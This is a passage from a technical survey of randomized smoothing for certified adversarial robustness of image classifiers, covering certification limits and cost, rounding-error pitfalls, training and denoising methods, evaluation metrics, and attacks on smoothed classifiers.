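Because some certificates may be false, Cohen and colleagues use the share of test images certified to calculate a lower bound on the share for which the smoothed classifier is correct and robust. They certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Their formula implies, with 99.9% confidence, that the classifier is correct and robust at this radius on at least 48.0% of those images.

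### The sampling ceiling

Even a perfect vote supports only a limited radius. If the true probability of the top class is $p$, all $n$ votes agree with probability $p^n$. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of $p$ at which this equals $\alpha$, so $\underline{p}=\alpha^{1/n}$, and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

This formula does not depend on the base classifier. Even a network that returned the same class everywhere could not be certified beyond the same ceiling, although it would be robust at any radius. The table gives the radius for $\alpha=0.001$, first when all votes agree and then when 99% of them do.

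| Samples | All votes agree | 99% of votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.31σ |

Extra samples soon stop helping when the vote is not unanimous, because the radii in the right-hand column cannot exceed $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\,\sigma = 2.33\sigma$. For unanimous votes the radius keeps growing, but very slowly. Certifying $3\sigma$ takes about 5,100 samples, $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 and $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million.

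On ImageNet, with $\sigma=0.5$ and 100,000 samples, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of images at a radius of 1.5 and none at 2.0, since the ceiling is 1.91. The ceiling depends much less on $\alpha$ than on the number of samples. With 100,000 samples, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the ceiling only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$.

### Cost and abstention

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, using 100,000 samples per image and a single graphics card. They certified only 500 images from the ImageNet validation set. At that speed, all 50,000 would have taken about 64 days. The noisy copies do not depend on one another, so more processors can share the work, but the total computation stays the same.

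Prediction takes much less computation than certification. PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 samples. At $\sigma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy was only slightly lower with 100 samples (65%) than with 10,000 (69%), because most of the abstentions at 100 samples were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway.

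These rates are for unaltered images, and an attacker can raise them without leaving the certified radius. Near the edge of the radius, the top class may be only slightly ahead. With two classes, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is 0.64. A change of length 0.6 could lower the top class's share to 53%, and PREDICT with 100 samples would then abstain more than 99% of the time. The attacker is still very unlikely to obtain a wrong answer, but can prevent the system from answering.

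Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a stated lead. In the same example, the top class keeps at least 75% of the vote for changes shorter than 0.30, so PREDICT with 100 samples would abstain at most about 3% of the time. With 10,000 samples, PREDICT would abstain less than 1% of the time if the top class had at least 53% of the vote, which it does for changes shorter than 0.60.

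### Faster certification

One way to save time is to stop sampling early. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if we fix the number of samples in advance, whereas a confidence sequence remains valid however often we check it. Václav Voráček applied confidence sequences to smoothing in 2024, in a method that still relies on real votes from the base classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that his method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 9.8 seconds for standard certification on the same hardware. With networks trained on noisy images, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 40.9% for his method and 41.4% for standard certification.

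Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing replaces most of the computation with a formula. It runs the network once on the original input and computes how the network's internal features would respond to small changes. It treats this response as linear, so Gaussian noise on the input becomes approximately Gaussian noise on the class scores. A second approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The method draws 100,000 such lists, which takes little compute because it doesn't involve the network, and counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability. It then computes a confidence bound and a radius as CERTIFY does.

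This took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, where standard certification took 123.5 seconds. The difference was larger on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a small network took 1.4 seconds, compared with 691 for standard certification.

The confidence bound that Lin and colleagues give covers only the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not the error of treating the network as linear, although they present the result as a formal guarantee. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but the noise on a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of 28. The radius theorem also requires the same base classifier at $x$ and at $x+\delta$, but this method builds a new linear approximation at each input.

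The paper's own results suggest that the error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, it reports a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius zero and $\sigma=0.5$, while standard certification gives 8.4%. Certified accuracy at radius zero is the share of images for which the right class has a confirmed majority of the noisy votes. On about 77% of the images, the new method therefore assigns the right class a majority that direct sampling did not confirm. Its radii are better treated as estimates than as certificates for the smoothed classifier.

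### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by openly accepting a weaker guarantee. They replace CERTIFY with a proxy test that adds noise to the input once, runs the network once and accepts the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold. The smoothed classifier still makes the prediction, by a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input.

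To set the threshold, they collect between 200 and 500 unlabelled inputs like those the system will receive and run the full certification on each. Approving an input that has a certificate is never an error, so only approvals of inputs without one count as possible errors. If the proxy approves $e$ such inputs out of $m$ calibration inputs in total, the estimated error rate is $(e+1)/(m+1)$, which counts the next, unseen input as an error. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps this rate below a limit.

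The limit has to be stricter than the error rate the user tolerates, because an attacker can also try to make the proxy approve. The proxy adds Gaussian noise, so the bound on Gaussian averages restricts how far a small change can raise its approval rate. For a tolerance of 5% and $\sigma=0.5$, the limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 0.75 it is 0.08%, which a calibration set of 500 cannot meet, because the estimate is $1/501$, or 0.2%, even with no errors.

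On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, standard certification with 2,000 samples certified 70.1% of predictions, while the proxy approved 56.1%. The proxy needed 51 runs of the network per image, including the 50 for the vote. At a radius of 0.5, standard certification certified 54.7% and the proxy approved 29.0%. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a combined system that runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. At a radius of 0.14, this system approved 72.4% of predictions and needed an average of 829 runs per image. It approved slightly more predictions than the full certificate alone because it allows some false approvals.

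For every input, the probability that CERTIFY issues a false certificate is at most $\alpha$. The proxy's guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs. With a tolerance of 5%, we should expect the proxy to approve at most 50 of every 1,000 inputs even though an attacker has changed the prediction. The probability of a false approval could still be close to 100% for a particular input. If a rare class makes up 5% of inputs, the proxy could be wrong about every member of that class without violating the guarantee.

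The 5% limit on false approvals is also a share of all inputs, so when the proxy approves only 29.0% of inputs, up to 17% of its approvals could be false. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to a rate above 5%. In one test at radius zero, the measured rate was 5.8%.

An attacker who can choose which original inputs to submit could pick ones where the proxy fails, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

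### Rounding errors

The radius theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each addition. Voráček and Hein showed that this can make a certificate from CERTIFY badly wrong. Their simplest example has a single input coordinate and the base classifier

$$f(v) = 1 \text{ if } (v-a)+a = v, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

with $a=210/255$. In exact arithmetic, the condition is always true. On a computer, subtracting $a$ and adding it back may not recover $v$, but it almost always does if $v$ was itself the result of adding noise to $a$. With $\sigma=0.5$, all 100,000 noisy copies of $a$ received class 1, which gives a certified radius of 1.9 with the Clopper–Pearson bound. But at an input of 0, only 0.82 away, just 46% of the noisy copies received class 1, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there.

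The theorem depends on the overlap between noisy copies of $x$ and of $x+\delta$, but rounding leaves traces of the original input in the last digits of the sum. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein found another value at most 2/255 away that could not produce at least 1% of the first value's noisy sums at $\sigma=1$. If this applies to half of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the probability that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is at most $0.99^{1536}$, or about one in five million.

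They used this to construct a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. It has a certified accuracy of 100% at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, yet every one has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company could hide such a construction inside an otherwise normal network and obtain false certificates on a test set it knows in advance. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, correcting the arithmetic hardly changed the certificates. Deliberate abuse therefore seems to be the main danger, although accidental errors in other networks remain possible. Their corrected procedure requires only a source of fair coin tosses, and it takes almost no extra time for images with a fixed set of brightness levels.

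Rounding can also affect the calculation of the radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked deterministic certificates by moving an input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then trying many neighbouring values that differ only in their last digits. They found adversarial examples inside the computed radius for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers, and for up to 15% of the inputs to a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. For these figures, they also measured the length of the change to the input in ordinary rounded arithmetic. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on that length instead, the attack succeeded less often but still worked.

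Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is unreliable because the error grows with the number of input coordinates and operations. Jin and colleagues could still attack some certificates after reducing the radius by 0.1. They propose using interval arithmetic to compute a lower and an upper limit at every step, rounding each outwards, and reporting the lower limit of the radius. Applied to smoothing, this would make the computation of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$ safe, but rounding would still leave traces in the noisy inputs, so the sampling procedure would need its own correction.

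## Training networks for larger certified radii

The radius theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if the classifier gives the same answer on nearly all noisy copies of an image. Networks trained only on clean images rarely do. Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained this way, had a certified accuracy of 8.4%. Better training can raise certified accuracy without changing the theorem or CERTIFY.

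### Training on noisy images

Cohen and colleagues use the geometry of high-dimensional noise to explain why networks trained on clean images can misclassify noisy ones. Gaussian noise on thousands of coordinates almost always moves an image far from where it started. At moderately high $\sigma$, natural and noisy images therefore occupy practically separate regions of the input space. A network trained only on clean images has no training examples from the noisy region, so its predictions there need not match the original label.

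The usual remedy is noise augmentation, which Lecuyer and colleagues had already used. Each time an image appears in training, the procedure adds fresh Gaussian noise to it and keeps the label. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

Cohen and colleagues justify this choice with an inequality. Let $F_y(v)$ be the probability that the network assigns to the right class $y$ at input $v$, which serves as a smooth substitute for a vote. A large radius requires a high average of $F_y$ over the noise, and

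$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[F_y(x+Z)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log F_y(x+Z)\big].$$

Noise augmentation maximises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the left-hand side, but the bound can be loose. If $F_y$ is 0.9 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.001 on the other 10%, its average is about 0.81, but that 10% accounts for 88% of the loss. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other training methods could do better.

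The noise level in training should match the one in certification. When Cohen and colleagues certified at $\sigma=0.5$ and varied the training noise, certified accuracy was lower whenever the two noise levels differed. Training with too little noise seemed to reduce accuracy more than training with too much.

Their ImageNet results from 2019 are the baseline for later work. Clean accuracy here means the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

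| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

No single classifier achieves all of these figures. The one that certifies 12% of images at a radius of 3.0 certifies only 38% at 0.5.

### The trade-off that σ controls

A radius $r$ can be certified only if the right class gets more than $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the vote. For a radius of 0.5, this threshold is 97.7% at $\sigma=0.25$, 84.1% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 69.1% at $\sigma=1$. More noise therefore lowers the required share, but it also reduces the share the right class gets. Cohen and colleagues measured the net effect on CIFAR-10. In the table, the column for radius zero gives clean accuracy.

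| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling of $3.81\sigma$, so training cannot remove them. Better training can raise every figure in the table at radii below that ceiling.

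### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues brought adversarial training to smoothing. They attack the smoothed classifier during training and teach the base classifier to handle noisy copies of the resulting images. For an image $x$, the attack looks for a change $\delta$ of limited ℓ2 length that maximises

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_y(x+\delta+Z_i)\Big),$$

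where $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are noise samples. This is the loss of the averaged prediction, which has a useful gradient, whereas a count of votes changes only in jumps. Once the attack has found $\delta$, the training step adds the same noise samples to $x+\delta$ and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies each copy as $y$. The method is expensive, because an attack of $T$ steps needs about $mT$ extra passes through the network for every image. Salman and colleagues kept $m$ between 1 and 8 during training.

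Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gives noticeably lower certified accuracy, although it protects the base classifier against attacks. It makes the classifier's answers stable under small changes to clean images, but the certificate depends on the classifier's votes on noisy copies, which lie much further from the originals.

The new training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at 1.0, with the same architectures and certification procedure as Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. Training on additional data raised the CIFAR-10 result at 0.5 to 63%. As in the ImageNet table above, these are the best results at each radius, taken from different models.

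If the training has not worked, CERTIFY finds less one-sided votes and returns smaller radii, but these are still valid.

Consistency regularisation, which Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin proposed in 2020, needs no attack. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss. Writing $F(v)$ for the network's full list of class probabilities at $v$ and $\hat F(x)$ for its average over noisy copies of $x$, they are

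$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat F(x)\,\|\,F(x+Z)\big)\big]+\eta\,H\big(\hat F(x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge, so the first term penalises predictions on noisy copies that differ from the average prediction. The second term is the entropy $H$, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. Without it, a network could minimise the first term by giving every class the same probability on every copy. The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the two terms.

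*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses this method for training because it was the fastest of the competitive ones. The method reached a certified accuracy of 58.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 37.8% at 1.0, nearly the same as adversarial training without extra data.

### Denoising before classification

All of these methods train the classifier to handle noise, which takes a lot of compute for a large network and is impossible for someone who can't change its weights. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and other colleagues introduced in 2020, instead places a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The combined model serves as $f$, so the certificate needs no new proof and holds however poor the denoiser is.

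The first version still required someone to train a denoiser. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Its training images are mixtures

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the timestep $t$ increases. The network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. For each noisy vote, diffusion-denoised smoothing then works as follows:

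1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image, as in ordinary smoothing.
2. Find the timestep at which the mixture has the same ratio of noise to image, $\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}=\sigma$. If $\sigma=0.5$ on the diffusion model's pixel scale, this gives $a_t=0.8$. Multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$, here 0.894, to put it in the form that the model expects.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the noise, subtract the estimate and undo the scaling.
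4. Classify the result with an off-the-shelf network.

An image generator would repeat the third step many times. Carlini and colleagues denoise only once because repeating the step is slow and accumulates errors, which move the result further from the original image.

The choice of classifier strongly affects certified accuracy. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used ResNet-110, the network from the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, and certified 45.2% of images at a radius of 0.5 without retraining it. Sun and colleagues used a larger, more accurate classifier with the same type of diffusion model and the same $\sigma$ of 0.25. Also without retraining, they certified 57.0%, about as much as adversarial training had achieved with ResNet-110.

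### Errors left by the denoiser

A single denoising step does not recover the original image. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise, substituting it into the formulas above gives

$$x_{\text{denoised}}=x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon).$$

The classifier therefore receives the clean image plus $\sigma$ times the estimation error. Hedayatnia and colleagues added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, denoised them and found that the results differed more from the originals as $\sigma$ grew, both in ℓ2 distance and on a measure of perceptual similarity. They call this a covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs follow a different distribution from the images it was trained on.

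Carlini and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps. This exposes it to typical errors, while Hedayatnia and colleagues look for unusually harmful ones. Their objective is

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_\epsilon\ -\log f_\phi\big(x_{\text{denoised}}(\epsilon)\big)_y\Big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the classifier's weights. The inner problem has no exact solution in practice, so they draw random noise and move it in the direction that increases the loss. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they take just one such step before training on the denoised result. Unlike the attack of Salman and colleagues, this one alters the noise and leaves the image itself alone. The altered noise is no longer Gaussian, but certification draws its own Gaussian samples, so the guarantee is unaffected.

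The table compares the training methods on CIFAR-10, all with ResNet-110 and the best $\sigma$ for each radius.

| Training method | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| The same, with extra data | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% |
| Consistency regularisation | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
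| Diffusion denoising, classifier not retrained | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned on random noise | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy over the best earlier method of 2.7 percentage points at a radius of 0.75 and 3.8 points at 1.00. At 0.75, the best earlier method was adversarial training, which reached 51.9%, a result that Salman and colleagues approached only with extra data. At 1.00, it was fine-tuned diffusion denoising. Both gains are uncertain because the new figures come from 500 test images. At 0.75, the new figure of 54.6% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so chance alone could produce the 2.7-point lead. At radii of 0.25 and 0.50, adversarial training with extra data is still at least as good.

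On ImageNet, fine-tuning on adversarial noise instead of random noise raised certified accuracy from 68% to 74% at a radius of 0.5, from 49% to 56% at 1.5 and from 22% to 29% at 3.0. These figures come from only 100 images, but accuracy was higher at all six radii tested.

### A noise level for each input

The best $\sigma$ differs from image to image, but choosing it separately for each one can invalidate the certificate. The radius theorem compares votes at $x$ and $x+\delta$ under the same noise level, so it no longer applies if an attacker's perturbation changes the chosen $\sigma$.

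Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid as long as $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region. To guarantee a constant $\sigma$, they use a second smoothed classifier whose classes are the available noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. This classifier picks a $\sigma$ for the image and certifies that no perturbation smaller than $R_\sigma$ would change the choice. The main classifier then uses that $\sigma$ and certifies its prediction up to a radius $R_c$. The final radius is the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and $R_c$, and each stage may fail with probability at most $\alpha/2$.

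To train the selector, they estimate the radius of each training image at every noise level. A wrong choice matters more for some images than others. If the three radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, only the middle noise level gives a certificate, whereas with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 the choice hardly matters. They therefore replace the single correct noise level with weights proportional to $e^{R_c}$, which gives the middle level 71% of the weight in the first case and 36% in the second.

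They compare their method with Multiscale, an earlier method that tries several noise levels and keeps the largest that yields a certificate. Both use fine-tuned models. The column for a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 shows diffusion-denoised smoothing without fine-tuning, also on CIFAR-10.

| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Multiscale | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| 0.50 | 49.5% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
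| 0.75 | 38.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| 1.25 | 19.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| 2.00 | 0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing improves on Multiscale by 15.6% at radius 0.50 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. These are relative gains, each equal to about six percentage points. Even without fine-tuning, the fixed noise level outperforms dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.25, but dual smoothing certifies some images at radii beyond the fixed level's sampling ceiling.

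ImageNet shows the same pattern. Dual smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 60.6% at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. A fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 gave 64.4%, 52.4%, 34.8% and 0% at the same radii. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds to certify an image, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing. A fixed noise level chosen for one particular radius is often faster and gives higher certified accuracy at that radius.

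### Average certified radius

Comparing methods at many radii is awkward, so since 2020 many papers have reported the average certified radius, which is the mean over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop using this metric.

The main example has two equally common classes and $\sigma=1$. The first classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half of the inputs, with a unanimous vote. The second classifier gives the right class 90% of the vote on every input. With 100,000 samples, the first gets a radius of 3.81 on half of the inputs and zero on the rest, for an average of 1.9. The second gets about 1.3 everywhere. The average radius is therefore higher for a classifier that ignores its input than for one that is always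 right and certifies every input at a radius of 1.

The ranking also depends on the number of samples. The second classifier leads by 0.756 to 0.750 with 100 samples, but the constant classifier leads by 0.913 to 0.909 with 200 and stays ahead with more.

The certified radius grows fastest when the right class's vote share is already high, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is steep near 1. Raising the share from 99% to 99.9% adds about $0.76\sigma$ to the radius, as much as raising it from zero to 78%. Raising the share from 10% to 49% adds nothing, because the right class can't be certified with less than half the votes.

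This bias seems to have influenced training methods. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that methods with a higher average radius than noise augmentation produced more images on which the right class had nearly 100% of the vote, but also more on which it had almost none. They also measured the size of each image's gradient during training, which is an indirect measure of its influence on the weights. Under noise augmentation, images on which the right class had less than half of the vote had gradients about twice as large as the others. Under CAT-RS, the method with the highest average radius they compared, the gradients of such images were only about a quarter as large as the others. A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues modified noise augmentation to discard hard images partway through training and concentrate on easy ones, and obtained the highest average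 radius yet reported on CIFAR-10.

A survey of papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 found ten that adapted the base network and claimed the best results to date. Seven based that claim on average certified radius alone and did not achieve higher certified accuracy at every radius.

The average radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. If one model's curve is higher everywhere, its average is higher too, so ranking models by average radius can be misleading only when their curves cross. The curves cross in the results of Hedayatnia and colleagues at $\sigma=0.25$. Fine-tuning on adversarial noise raised the average radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.621 to 0.658 but lowered clean accuracy from 79.0% to 76.4%. Certified accuracy was higher at radii 0.5 and 0.75 and slightly lower at 0.25.

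Sun and colleagues propose instead reporting how the right class's vote share is distributed over the test images. Apart from the sampling margin, this distribution gives certified accuracy at any radius. For example, at $\sigma=0.5$, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is the share of images on which the right class gets more than 84.1% of the vote.

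## Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Measuring the certification gap requires an attack on the smoothed classifier $g$ itself. Attacks designed for ordinary networks work badly on $g$, and a weak attack makes the gap look larger than it is.

### Estimating a gradient from noisy copies

A tiny change to the input almost never changes which class wins the vote, so the vote gives PGD no useful gradient. Salman and colleagues therefore attack the probability $F_y$ that the network assigns to the right class $y$, averaged over $m$ noisy copies of the input.

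An attack with 20 steps and 128 noise samples per step takes 2,560 forward and backward passes through the network per image, compared with 20 for the same attack on the base classifier $f$. Salman and colleagues reuse the same samples at every step to keep the attack stable. The final perturbation may then work better on those samples than on others, so testing whether it succeeded requires fresh noise.

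Another estimate uses only the network's outputs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_y(x+Z)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,F_y(x+Z)\big].$$

The formula also holds with votes in place of $F_y$, so an attacker can apply it to $g$ directly. Salman and colleagues found this attack quite weak and suspect that the gradient estimate varies too much from sample to sample. A rough calculation supports this explanation. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images with the vote evenly split, the random error in an estimate from 128 samples is nearly nine times as long as the gradient. It takes almost 10,000 samples to make the two equal.

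Attacking the base classifier $f$ and hoping that the result also fools the smoothed classifier $g$ takes less computation but is unreliable. In one example from *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) attacked an ImageNet network with a noise level of $\sigma=0.05$. They perturbed the input until $f$ changed its answer, then kept moving in the same direction. $g$ changed its answer only after a further ℓ2 distance of about 4.

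The distance between the two boundaries depends on their shape. If the region of the correct class bulges outwards, noise easily carries an image out of it, and smoothing shrinks the region. If the wrong class bulges into the region, smoothing pushes the boundary away from the image, as seems to have happened in this example.

### Two attack objectives

An attacker who averages over noise can do so in two ways. The first is to maximise the average loss over noisy copies,

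$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log F_y(x+\delta+Z_i).$$

The second is to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives the loss of the averaged prediction. Salman and colleagues call this attack SmoothAdv and also use this loss in training. In their view, the first objective finds adversarial examples of the base classifier that tolerate noise, whereas the second directly lowers the smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class.

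A constructed example with two classes shows how far the objectives can disagree. Suppose the attacker is choosing between two changes to an image.

| | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $F_y$ on the noisy copies | 0.4 on all | 0.9 on 80%, 0.000001 on 20% |
| Average loss | 0.92 | 2.85 |
| Loss of the averaged prediction | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Votes for the right class | 0% | 80% |

The average loss is higher for the second change because the network is wrong and extremely confident on a fifth of the copies, even though the right class keeps a comfortable majority. The loss of the averaged prediction is higher for the first change, which does fool $g$.

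The gradients differ in the same way. With two classes, the network computes $F_y$ from the margin between its two scores. The gradient of the average loss weights each noisy copy's margin by $1-F_y$, so copies that the network already gets badly wrong count the most. Under SmoothAdv the weight is proportional to $F_y(1-F_y)$, which is largest when the two classes are nearly tied and a small further change could flip the copy's vote.

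SmoothAdv still maximises a substitute for the attacker's real aim, which is to make the right class lose the vote. If $F_y$ is 0.51 on 60% of the copies and 0.1 on the rest, the average is 0.35, yet the right class wins the vote. Multiplying the network's scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities would push every $F_y$ towards 0 or 1 and bring the average closer to the true vote share. It would also flatten the gradient almost everywhere, and Salman and colleagues leave open whether this would make a better attack.

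### Attacks with full access to the network

Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ to test how close adversarial examples lie to the certified radius. They ran CERTIFY on each image, kept the images that the classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius $R$, and searched for adversarial examples beyond $R$. Their version of PGD took 20 steps of length 0.1 and drew 1,000 new noise samples at each step. It succeeded on 17% of the images within $1.5R$ and on 53% within $2R$.

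For a linear classifier, a perfect attack would succeed on every image at a distance just beyond $R$. The 83% of images that survived at $1.5R$ could mean that the smoothed network is more robust than its certificates show, or that the attack was too weak. There is good reason to suspect the latter. The attack maximised the average loss, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not the right objective and that effective attacks on smoothing were outside the scope of their paper. The step size may also have limited the attack. For images with the largest possible certificates, $2R$ is about 1.96, while 20 steps of 0.1 cover at most 2.0, so the attack had to move in almost a straight line to reach the limit.

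The success rates are therefore lower bounds on the share of images with an adversarial example at each distance. The second rate implies that the true radius is less than twice the certified radius for about half of the certified images, so no improved proof could double the certified radius of those images for the same classifier.

Salman and colleagues tested SmoothAdv on the CIFAR-10 models that Cohen and colleagues had trained. They used 20 steps and varied the number of noise samples between 1 and 128. With a single sample, SmoothAdv was a weaker attack than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. It became stronger as the number of samples rose, and the gap between certified and empirical accuracy narrowed. They saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 samples.

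The levelling off suggests that noise in the gradient no longer limits the attack at 128 samples. More steps or different starting points might still find adversarial examples that the attack misses. The earlier attack used 1,000 samples, so a shortage of samples cannot explain its weakness. Salman and colleagues attribute the weakness to the objective, but their evidence is the earlier attack's poor results. A direct comparison of both objectives on the same networks would be more convincing.

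Some comparisons do not depend on how good the attack is. The certified accuracy of the networks that Salman and colleagues trained with SmoothAdv was higher than the empirical accuracy of the older networks under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and empirical accuracy is an upper bound, so a better attack or a tighter proof could only widen the new networks' lead.

### Attacks that see only the answer

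Many real attackers can query a system and see its answers but not its weights. Maho and colleagues tested three attacks that need only the predicted class, using 200 ImageNet images and up to 2,000 queries per image. Each query returned the majority class among 10, 50 or 100 noisy copies of the input. They smoothed a standard network at $\sigma=0.05$, which lowered its accuracy by 3%, and at $\sigma=0.15$, which lowered it by 12%. They also smoothed a network trained on noisy images at $\sigma=0.25$.

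All three attacks use a binary search. Given the original image and a misclassified one, the attacker tests the midpoint of the line between them, keeps the half on which the answer changes, and repeats. The search relies on an image always getting the same answer. Near the boundary of $g$, a vote over a few noisy copies is close to a coin toss, so the search ends at a more or less random point there.

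This harms HopSkipJump most, because it estimates the slope of the boundary by testing noisy versions of the point it has found. If the point is off the boundary, the classifier may give all of these versions the same answer, and the attack sometimes crashes. SurFree doesn't estimate a slope but relies on the boundary being smooth. RayS uses the binary search only to refine its result, and smoothing hindered it less than the other two.

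The settings that best stopped these attacks are the opposite of those that give large certificates. Smaller votes forced the attacker to make larger changes, while raising $\sigma$ reduced accuracy without making the attacks much harder. The noise-trained network at $\sigma=0.25$ had larger certified radii than the standard network at $\sigma=0.15$ but was no more accurate and no more robust to the attacks. Against RayS, it did worse than the unsmoothed standard network.

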